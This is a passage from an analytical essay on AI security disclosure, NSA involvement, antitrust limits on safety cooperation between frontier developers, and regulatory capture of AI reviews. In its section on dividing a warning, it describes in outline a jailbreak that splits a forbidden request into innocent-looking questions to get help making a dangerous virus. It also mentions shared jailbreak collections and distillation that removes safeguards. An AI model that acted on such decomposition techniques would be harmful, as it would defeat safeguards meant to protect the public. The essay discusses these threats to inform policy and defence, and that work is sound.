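He also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses. The agency protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so a flaw it hears about early could be useful for spying until others repair it. Only people with access to classified information know whether that happened here. But the NSA was considering requiring a "first look", according to a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. If it got one, the same conflict would arise with each new finding.

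### Whether to slow the research

A day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supported holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use but opposed slowing the research that produces them. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) also welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers. She opposed a slowdown because nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies, and because people trust encryption only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. She has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, although her argument does not depend on it.

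The argument for a pause is that an unpublished attack can be stolen. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Goldwasser's reasoning is stronger if rivals are close to making the same discovery themselves, and weaker if theft would save them years. Outsiders cannot tell which is true while the findings are secret.

Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was reportedly also considering security clearances for people who do such work and limits on what customers can ask models to do. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's view that slowing research would not stop adversaries, and did not mention a pause. In a podcast episode broadcast the next day, Altman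 said the government was right to decide how this work proceeds and "who sees what when". On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If the sources are right, the companies lost the freedom to continue because they reported what they had found. Their rivals will have noticed, and a developer that makes a similar discovery may hesitate before reporting it to the NSA.

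### What early access is worth

Cloudflare's shares rose 15% on the day after Prince's posts. Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is "Vagueposting About the End of the Internet"*, pointed out that the company had offered post-quantum encryption since 2022 and had advertised this days before the announcement. The rise followed a public warning, so it is not evidence that Cloudflare misused its briefing. But the company benefited from being able to say truthfully that it knew something its customers did not.

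Early access to a model is more valuable than a briefing because a company can build products with it. Under OpenAI's Daybreak partner programme, security firms apply, build a service with help from OpenAI's engineers and then launch it. Cisco and CrowdStrike belong to both Daybreak and Glasswing. A new security company without access to either programme's models has to compete with firms that have had months to learn what the models find and adapt their products.

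The companies had good safety reasons to choose these partners. A fix at Microsoft or Apple protects an enormous number of people, and large firms can usually guard a dangerous model better than a start-up. But choosing organisations by how many people depend on them means choosing market leaders, even if nobody intends to favour them. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could look for flaws in its systems with a tool that most of its competitors could not buy.

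Stopping partners from selling what they build would reduce their advantage, but it would also hurt the organisations with the least protection. A rural hospital is unlikely to run a specialised security model itself. OpenAI argues that partner services let customers benefit from such models without setting up their own programmes, and for many small organisations buying these services is probably the only realistic way to get this protection. The seller will have to be a company that had early access, at least until equally capable models go on general sale.

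## When information reaches rival developers

When a frontier developer finds a danger in AI models, the companies that most need the warning are its rivals. Some of what it could tell them is safety knowledge, such as a new danger, a failed safeguard or an attack under way, and the public gains when every developer has it. Other details are commercial, such as release dates, prices, planned abilities and reserved computing power. Rivals that know these details about each other can compete less hard.

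Suppose two developers each have a model nearly ready. Each would like three more months to work on it, but plans to launch in March because it fears the other will launch first. If they talk and learn that both would rather wait until June, both can wait without losing customers. Customers then get the new models three months late and keep paying for the old ones. But the developers might also spend those months testing for dangers, so the delay could both harm customers and protect the public.

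### How rivals learn about each other

Developers sometimes deal with each other directly, as in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thought that most joint testing of this kind was unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, but saw a weakness in the 2025 tests because they covered only models already on sale. Testing unreleased models would catch dangers earlier but could let a rival work out what the other company was about to sell.

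Information can also travel through an intermediary. An independent evaluator may work for several developers, as METR does, and a regulator receives information from all of them. Competitors can coordinate through such a body without speaking to each other. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the intermediary is the hub and its separate dealings with each company are the spokes. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers to keep popular toys out of discount warehouse clubs. Each maker took part on the understanding that its competitors would too, and in 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the makers had in effect agreed with one another. Courts look for an understanding that connects the competitors, because using the same intermediary is not illegal in itself.

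Felstead examined a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which every developer would separately hire the same auditor. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, the auditor would tell the others, and they would pause work on similar models. Felstead warned that this might count as a coordinated limit on output, since one developer's failed test would stop another's work. The developers would have a better defence if the auditor was independent and the tests left it no discretion.

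The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) advises companies that use benchmarking services to check what data goes into them and whether the results could affect decisions that competitors should make independently. The same check would suit an AI evaluator. It could safely tell its clients that an attack had defeated the safeguards of two out of five developers, but it should not tell them that two of the five plan to launch in April.

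Officials who review several companies' models before release will often know their launch dates. If an official tells each company that the others have agreed to delay their launches, the official is coordinating them much as Toys "R" Us coordinated toy makers, though for a public purpose.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output without considering whether they had benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A developer that pauses entirely on its own has made no agreement, so it does not violate Section 1. The two developers in the example face more legal risk, because a court could infer an agreement from their conversation and their later actions.

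Public safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published by Just Security, concludes that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason. The lawyers who wrote it have a stake in the matter, since their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, helped to develop a bill that would create an exemption.

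States and private plaintiffs can sue as well as federal officials, and private plaintiffs can generally claim three times their losses. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit shows that a company's lawyers have to consider more than the current administration's views, although the accusation does not prove that the companies had an agreement.

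The closest official guidance concerns cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned, according to Mondaq's summary, that information about attacks is highly technical and very different from information about current and future prices or output. The law firm Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that the statement offered no protection from lawsuits. The next year, Congress included an antitrust exemption in its law on sharing cybersecurity information. A draft House bill would extend that law through fiscal 2035, ArcaMax reported in June 2026, but political objections to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had helped delay a long renewal. The exemption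 covers threats to computer systems, so it would probably cover a warning about hackers stealing a model, but not a warning that the model can help someone make a biological virus.

Companies also lost their general guidance on working with competitors when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. Those guidelines had included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm, such as those between companies that together held no more than 20% of a market. Felstead doubted that leading AI developers would have qualified. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what a replacement should contain, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained that the withdrawal had left businesses "in the dark". The agencies had issued nothing specific to AI safety by August, according to Just Security.

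### Whether government involvement protects the companies

Felstead wrote that developers do not violate antitrust law when they pause because a law or regulation requires it. The American reviews of 2026 are voluntary, so developers that delay their launches together could not rely on that defence. Informal approval from officials does not give immunity either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies accused of fixing prices were not immune just because government employees might have known about their conduct and tacitly approved it.

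Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue over a plan. The department may decline to answer, can change its mind and cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing. Felstead also mentioned section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. He left its use for AI to later research.

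A developer can show its own test results to the government without making an agreement with a rival. The legal risk arises when developers agree with each other on what they will all do. Suppose several developers are willing to give officials 60 days with each new model instead of 30, but none will do so alone for fear of falling behind. If they agreed to do it together, they would all delay their launches, and a court might treat that as restricting output. Congress could remove the risk by requiring all developers to give officials 60 days.

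### The Frontier Model Forum

Most of the known sharing between American developers goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit founded in 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By March 2025, all the members had signed an agreement to share safety information, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year defining its scope, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary.

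Under the agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members can share vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and threats, such as details of people trying to break into a model. They can also share "capabilities of concern", including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. None of these categories covers prices, launch dates or computing plans. The capabilities category is the hardest to keep free of commercial information. A model that is newly good at hacking is probably also newly good at writing software, so a rival who hears about the hacking learns something about the next product.

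Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. Felstead found very few public details about how the exchange works. Without figures on how many warnings led a member to change a safeguard, outsiders cannot tell how much safer the agreement has made members' models.

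Antitrust worries have limited what members discuss, including distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the answers of another company's model. The new model can reproduce many of the original's abilities without its safeguards. American developers have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. An attacker can spread its questions across several developers, so they would need to compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use to detect it. Meserole testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Their caution is understandable, because a distilled model competes with the original. Members therefore have a commercial reason as well as a security reason to stop distillation, and an agreement to cut off the same customers could look like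 a boycott.

### Proposals for an exemption

Felstead set out four ways to make room for safety cooperation:

- Congress could amend a 1993 law on joint research, which already guarantees many research ventures a hearing under the rule of reason. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, and he would make an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.
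- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
- The agencies could write new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety work, or at least promise to judge it under the rule of reason.
- The Justice Department could encourage developers to ask for business review letters.

He thought legislation would give the most lasting protection, though he expected gridlock in Congress. He conceded that most safety cooperation is probably legal already. He attributed the damage to uncertainty, because developers may decide that the financial and reputational harm from a regulator's action against them would outweigh the benefits of working together. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other developers.

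The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026 by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would let companies exchange information about listed dangers, including weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of human control over AI. Companies could also agree to delay training or releasing models, if they first told the Justice Department in writing which danger they wanted to reduce and what they planned to restrict. In court, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the danger. Companies that received information would need internal controls to stop staff from using it for anything else.

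The bill's safeguards for competition are weaker for delays than for information sharing. It explicitly rules out price-fixing, market division, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information under the sharing clause but not under the clause on delays, even though delays restrict competition more. A court could still find that companies dividing a market were not acting exclusively for safety. Companies would not need the department's approval before starting a delay, and the department would have to keep their notice secret, so customers might never learn why several models had arrived late. The bill also has no expiry date.

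The main objection to writing an exemption into law is that exemptions tend to outlive their purpose. Most contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of antitrust experts, opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One argued that technology could make a statute obsolete, while agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. Another cited a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. An expiry date would make Congress reconsider the exemption, but the 2015 law had one, and its lapses left companies unsure of their protection.

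Others distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That charge would be right if a pause also bound the followers, but it is less clear if only the leading developers paused, since everyone else would have time to catch up.

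The case for protecting the exchange of safety knowledge is much stronger than the case for protecting private agreements to delay. Guidance could settle most doubts about exchanging safety knowledge, although it would not stop private lawsuits. A legal requirement to delay would protect the companies and leave the decision with public officials. Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that Congress has passed no such requirement, and that a danger may arise before it does.

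### Developers outside the club

According to Just Security, neither SpaceX's AI division nor any start-up belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Members that receive a collection of jailbreaks can test their safeguards against it before attackers try. A developer outside the forum may not learn of a jailbreak until someone uses it. It may also find it harder to comply with California's requirement that large developers explain how they assess catastrophic risks, because it cannot design a test for a danger it does not know about.

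Developers of open-weight models need warnings especially early, because they cannot recall or repair copies already downloaded. Meta, which has released many such models, belongs to the Forum, but smaller open-weight developers do not. An exemption alone would not help them much, because the Schiff-Banks bill would allow small companies to share information but would not oblige anyone to share with them. If members agreed to withhold warnings to weaken a competitor, the bill's exclusion of boycotts should allow a lawsuit against them, though a plaintiff would struggle to prove the motive.

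The Forum can reasonably argue for a small membership, because a secret is more likely to leak as more companies hear it. An evaluator could reduce this risk by testing a nonmember's model against a new jailbreak and reporting only whether the safeguards held, so the nonmember would not receive instructions that could leak.

### One warning, divided among its recipients

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model that it plans to launch on 14 April. It finds that someone who splits a forbidden request into a dozen innocent-looking questions can get real help with making a dangerous virus. Two rivals' public models have the same weakness, and the method has already been tried from several accounts. The developer designs a better filter and decides to postpone the launch by six weeks. It could divide what it knows as follows.

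| Detail | Regulator | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a request can defeat the safeguards | At once | At once, whether or not they belong to the Forum | Once developers have had time to respond |
| The exact questions and answers | Testers with secure systems | Security staff at affected companies who can protect them | No |
| How the new filter works | Yes | Enough to build similar protection | In outline |
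| Accounts that tried the method | Yes, within privacy law | Companies those accounts may also target | No |
| The unreleased model's name and other abilities | What the review requires | No | At launch |
| The launch date and the delay | If the model is under review | No | When the company announces it |

The developer also has to avoid revealing its plans through the wording of a warning. If it writes "We found this in our final test before launch," rivals can infer that a new model is weeks away. It could instead write "current safeguards may fail against this method," which gives rivals what they need to protect their own models without revealing the launch. The regulator can remove the developer's name before forwarding the warning, although rivals in such a small industry may guess it.

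Each rival should then decide for itself whether to change its safeguards or its launch date. If officials think every developer should wait, they can use a legal power to require a delay and give their reasons in public. They should not persuade each company privately by telling it what the others plan to do.

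## How reliance on developers' information can lead to regulatory capture

A regulator that gets most of its knowledge from the companies it oversees may end up regulating for their benefit. Marcus and several senators warned of this at the 2023 hearing. Social scientists have studied the problem, called regulatory capture, for more than fifty years, but they disagree about how it happens. Companies may ask for rules that keep rivals out, reward officials for silence, send more documents than officials can read, or persuade officials to see problems as the industry does. A remedy for one may not work on another. For instance, a ban on gifts won't stop an official from favoring a company he or she sincerely agrees with.

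### Rules that companies ask for

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. This challenged the belief that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Stigler treated regulation as a product that companies obtain from government, often to keep out new competitors. He became the best-known theorist of regulatory capture, although his article never used that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

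Companies have an advantage over customers in lobbying regulators because there are few companies and each has a lot to gain. Suppose a licensing rule costs 10 million customers $5 a year each, and five established companies share the resulting $50 million. Each company gains $10 million a year, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while a customer has little reason to spend a day fighting over $5.

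If Stigler's theory is right, leading AI developers would support licences, and the conditions would resemble what those developers already do. Sam Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency fits this prediction, but the letter from Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and others opposing Biden's much lighter reporting rules does not. ProMarket (2021), a publication on competition and regulation, noted that companies in other industries also oppose new rules too often for Stigler's theory to explain how regulation begins.

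Later researchers therefore widened the idea of capture. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call it "corrosive capture" when companies weaken or remove rules, and they think this is now probably more common than the kind Stigler described. An AI developer could gain from strict licensing that keeps newcomers out or from lax licensing that approves everything.

Companies that support a rule because it benefits them may also have allies who sincerely believe in it. Economists call such a coalition "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they sold more. The R Street Institute compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. But a rule may still be good even if some of its supporters profit from it, so the coalition alone doesn't prove capture.

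### Rewards for staying silent

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) explained capture as a result of regulators having information that legislators lack. In their model, Congress pays a company to produce something but cannot tell whether the company's costs are high or low. A low-cost company can pretend to have high costs and keep the difference. Congress relies on an agency to investigate, and sometimes the agency finds proof that costs are low. The agency cannot forge this proof, but it can hide it by reporting that it found nothing.

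The company will pay for silence if silence is worth enough. Congress can prevent this by rewarding the agency for reporting, provided that:

(1 + λ) × (s₁ − s₀) ≥ R

Here s₁ is what the agency receives if it reveals the proof, s₀ is what it receives if it reports nothing, and R is the profit the company keeps if the proof stays hidden. λ (lambda) is the extra cost to the company of each dollar of benefit it passes to officials secretly or indirectly. If the company must spend $2 to give officials something worth $1, λ is 1. If R is $10 million and λ is 1, the reward for revealing the proof must be at least $5 million, because matching it would cost the company the full $10 million.

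Companies can reward regulators with things other than cash. Laffont and Tirole listed the hope of a later job in the industry, personal friendships, donations to politicians who have influence over the agency, and a company's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. An AI testing body that depends on developers' goodwill for access also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, even if none of its staff wants to work for them.

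Governments are unlikely to pay officials millions of dollars for each unwelcome finding, but they can make favours harder to deliver, for example by making officials wait before they join a company they supervised. Laffont and Tirole mainly concluded that Congress would also reduce R, the amount at stake. In their model, Congress does this by giving the company weaker incentives to cut costs, which leaves less profit to hide but makes production less efficient. The threat of capture therefore reduces efficiency even if nobody ever takes a bribe.

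AI regulators could give developers less reason to hide worrying test results by having more options than approving or blocking a model. For example, a developer would lose less if a result led to a $5 million filter instead of a $50 million delay. But a filter may not be enough for a serious danger.

In the model, evidence is clear once the agency has it. AI test results are often ambiguous, so an official could help a developer by calling a result inconclusive, without hiding anything. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models an agency that employs a series of experts, each for a short time, who can sometimes conceal evidence. Such an agency resembles a testing institute whose staff expect to return to industry in a few years.

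### More information than officials can read

Companies can also capture an agency by giving it too much information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) examines how American agencies write rules, especially on pollution. The law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives but sets almost no limit on how long or technical comments may be. Well-funded companies send letters, studies, objections and requests for reconsideration for years. Public-interest groups run out of money or expertise and drop out, and the agency then hears mostly from the industry.

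In Wagner's theory, unlike the others, capture can happen even when officials are honest and determined to resist, and the companies may not intend to overwhelm them. Suppose a developer sends 6,000 pages about a new model, and an official can carefully read 50 pages a day. Four officials would need 30 days, the whole review period under the June order, so they would have no time to test anything. Language models also make long documents much less work to write.

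As remedies, she proposed that judges defer less to an agency when only one side had taken an active part in making the rule. She also proposed that agencies appoint advocates for people who would otherwise go unrepresented, and make participants condense their submissions. An AI regulator could require a short summary in a fixed format and penalise a developer that left out a serious danger.

Wagner was writing about public proceedings, in which outsiders at least start with a right to comment. Outsiders had no opportunity to comment on the unpublished AI framework of August 2026.

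### Officials who come to agree with the industry

In the legal scholar James Kwak's account of cultural capture, officials accept the industry's view of the world so fully that they think the best way to serve the public is to do what the industry wants. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this slow spread of ideas with older theories, which explain capture by material interests.

Kwak thought officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, know socially, or consider higher in status. All three could apply to AI. Government testers and developers' researchers belong to a small profession, attend the same events and have often worked together. When OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington during the GPT-5.6 review, officials could get quick answers, but they also heard OpenAI's interpretation of each result before anyone else's.

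If the theory of cultural capture is right, banning gifts and delaying job moves between agencies and companies will have limited effect. Kwak suggested recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds and appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue the opposite case. Cultural capture is the hardest kind of capture to prove, since officials may agree with a company because it is right.

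### How to tell capture from influence

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission. The older such a commission became, he wrote, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that Olney was only predicting what the commission would do. They think people diagnose capture far too readily, often just because an industry has done well under a rule.

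They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. What the public interest requires, stated clearly enough that evidence could prove the claim wrong.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. That the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The public interest is the hardest to establish because people disagree about it. Carpenter suggested on ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed could serve as a benchmark. Capture would then mean that an industry had pulled an agency away from the purpose of those laws.

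Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regulator. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare. A weakly captured AI regulator would need reform, but abolishing it would make the public worse off.

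Some famous cases of alleged capture do not pass the test. In 1927 American regulators refused to open more radio frequencies to broadcasting. Moss and a colleague, Jonathan Decker, found essentially no evidence that established stations had improperly pressured the regulators, although many scholars had attributed the decision to stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Every major interest group, including listeners and the makers of radio sets, had supported the refusal. This finding weakens the common belief that broadcasters controlled their regulator from the start, but it does not refute Wheeler's account of how they later shed their duties.

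The cut in the AI review period from 90 days to 30 clearly benefited developers. To show capture under this test, a critic would need evidence that the longer period would have served the public better, perhaps because testers were finding serious problems after day 30. The critic would also need evidence that pressure from developers changed the decision. Trump reportedly worried about delays anyway and might have chosen 30 days without being asked.

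The August framework is harder to judge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a chance to influence it by commenting on a draft, but outsiders cannot compare that draft with the final version to see whether the comments weakened it, improved it or changed nothing. Carpenter's benchmark cannot be applied either, because Congress has not passed a law defining what the reviews should achieve. Capture of the American reviews is therefore possible but unproven. Officials could make it easier to assess by publishing the companies' comments.

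### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a regulator relying on a company's information and not getting enough of it. Two of the airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was pitched up too steeply.

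American law lets the FAA delegate parts of its safety approval to a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, the company pays these employees, but they act on the FAA's behalf when they check that a design meets the rules. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

Boeing first described MCAS as a minor system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not.

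Boeing also withheld the result of a 2012 simulator test. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the outcome would be catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. A U.S. House committee found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but that nobody told the FAA.

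Boeing had a commercial reason to make the software seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

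In September 2020, the committee's Democratic majority published its final report, which blamed mistaken engineering assumptions, concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical specialists after Boeing objected. An international panel of aviation regulators had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. However, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its certification process and that delegation was sound.

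The evidence about MCAS itself suggests deception more than capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The FAA approved an unsafe design partly because it did not know what the design did. The managers' decision to overrule specialists is better evidence of capture, since the managers had the information and sided with the company. Lax delegation makes both problems more likely, because an agency that has handed over most of the checking is easier to deceive and has fewer experts willing to contradict the manufacturer.

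Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the certification of critical new design features. Managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised the unit where these employees work in ways that made interference and retaliation harder but still possible.

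AI regulators could impose the same duty to report changes on developers. A developer might show officials a model and then, before launch, retrain it, connect it to new tools or remove a limit on how long it can work alone. Reviewing models close to launch, as reportedly happens under the August framework, reduces this risk but doesn't cover changes made afterwards. The Boeing case also points to a risk in the September accord, which leaves AI companies to arrange their own audits. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which proposed that governments license private regulators, acknowledged that a private regulator competing for AI companies' business might help them cheat.

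### Evidence of influence on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed study of capture in AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and other groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. They gave interviewees a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

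| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, hearings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who may then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what to disclose and what to withhold | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
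| Media capture | Influence journalists and news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to campaigns or favours to officials | 4 |
| Information overload | Send more than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of regulators or standards bodies | 1 |

A former congressional staffer said that companies set the agenda by arguing about technical details, which they prefer because they know far more about them than officials do and can produce more statistics. Officials can lose such an argument even when their concern is justified. The flood of documents that Wagner describes came up only once, perhaps because it happens mostly when agencies write detailed rules, and AI had almost no such rules at the time.

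Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would protect incumbents, and only three discussed effects on competition. A former staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they could avoid new spending while competitors had to catch up. An economist at a think tank suggested, however, that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

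Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and the list they showed them may have prompted some answers. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, which is weak evidence of how much it changed policy. At the time of the interviews, before the American reviews of 2026, companies had no government approval to win or lose.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The argument that most often accompanied these instances was that regulation stifles innovation. They urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but say they did not try to measure how common it is. Some of their mechanisms, such as breaking copyright or labour law, are misconduct that would not by itself meet Carpenter and Moss's test.

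Companies put a lot of effort and money into political influence. The number of American lobbyists working on AI rose 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite. Birhane and colleagues report that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each contributed $1 million to Donald Trump, and that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of a political fund that has tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

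People also move between government and AI companies. Cédric O, formerly France's minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral, then lobbied for an exemption from European rules that would have benefited the company. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft as a policy executive. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Companies have also paid for technical advisers in congressional offices that could not afford their own. These cases show that companies had access to policymakers and, in Mistral's case, an attempt to change a rule for private benefit, but they do not prove that policy became worse for the public.

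Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that AI safety rules are especially open to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three of his reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Metcalf also examines several proposed safeguards and, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, finds them insufficient or underdeveloped. His reasons are plausible, but they do not make strong capture inevitable. Medical device makers also know more than their regulator about a changing technology, but Carpenter judged capture there to be weak.

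### Reasons to expect less capture

Officials need contact with developers to learn enough to regulate them. The American testers who found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, for example, needed contact with OpenAI to find them. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, argues that when an industry is very complex, honest regulators may make decisions that seem to favour it because they depend on its expertise. The result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

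Officials depend less on companies if they have their own expertise. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, found that American public health agencies with strong scientific staffs were more independent of industry than the agency that oversees gun dealers. McCarty recommends that officials be able to train and build careers outside the regulated companies. Some economists would also split oversight among several regulators, so that a company would have to win over all of them. But McCarty's analysis suggests that in AI, dividing a small number of experts among several agencies could make each agency more dependent on developers.

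Public-interest groups can act as a further check. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving such a group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with companies and the same power to take violators to court. A company that wanted a favour would then have to win over the group as well as the officials. Because companies might capture the group too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to let rival groups compete for its role.

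Their proposal would need changes for AI, because a group that saw everything would learn how to defeat safeguards and what each developer planned to sell. Instead, a few of its members could get security clearances and read the full files under a duty of secrecy. They would keep the right to say publicly that they disagreed with a decision. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has some of these features, but METR gets its access from the company and takes no part in negotiations with officials.

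Developers also disagree with one another, which makes it harder for the industry to get what it wants. OpenAI criticised the kind of hand-picked access Anthropic used for Mythos, and companies that release open-weight models have opposed rules that closed developers could accept. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safety rules, while Brockman was helping to fund the other side. Officials can use this rivalry by asking one company to check another's claims. Rivalry protects less against capture when all the leading developers want the same thing, such as keeping their test results secret.

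Officials have sometimes acted against a developer's wishes, as with the ban on Anthropic's models and the limited launch of GPT-5.6, so the industry does not fully control its regulator. But these actions also give companies more reason to hire former officials, fund politicians and stay on good terms with the people who decide when their models go on sale.

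## How official discretion can favour particular companies

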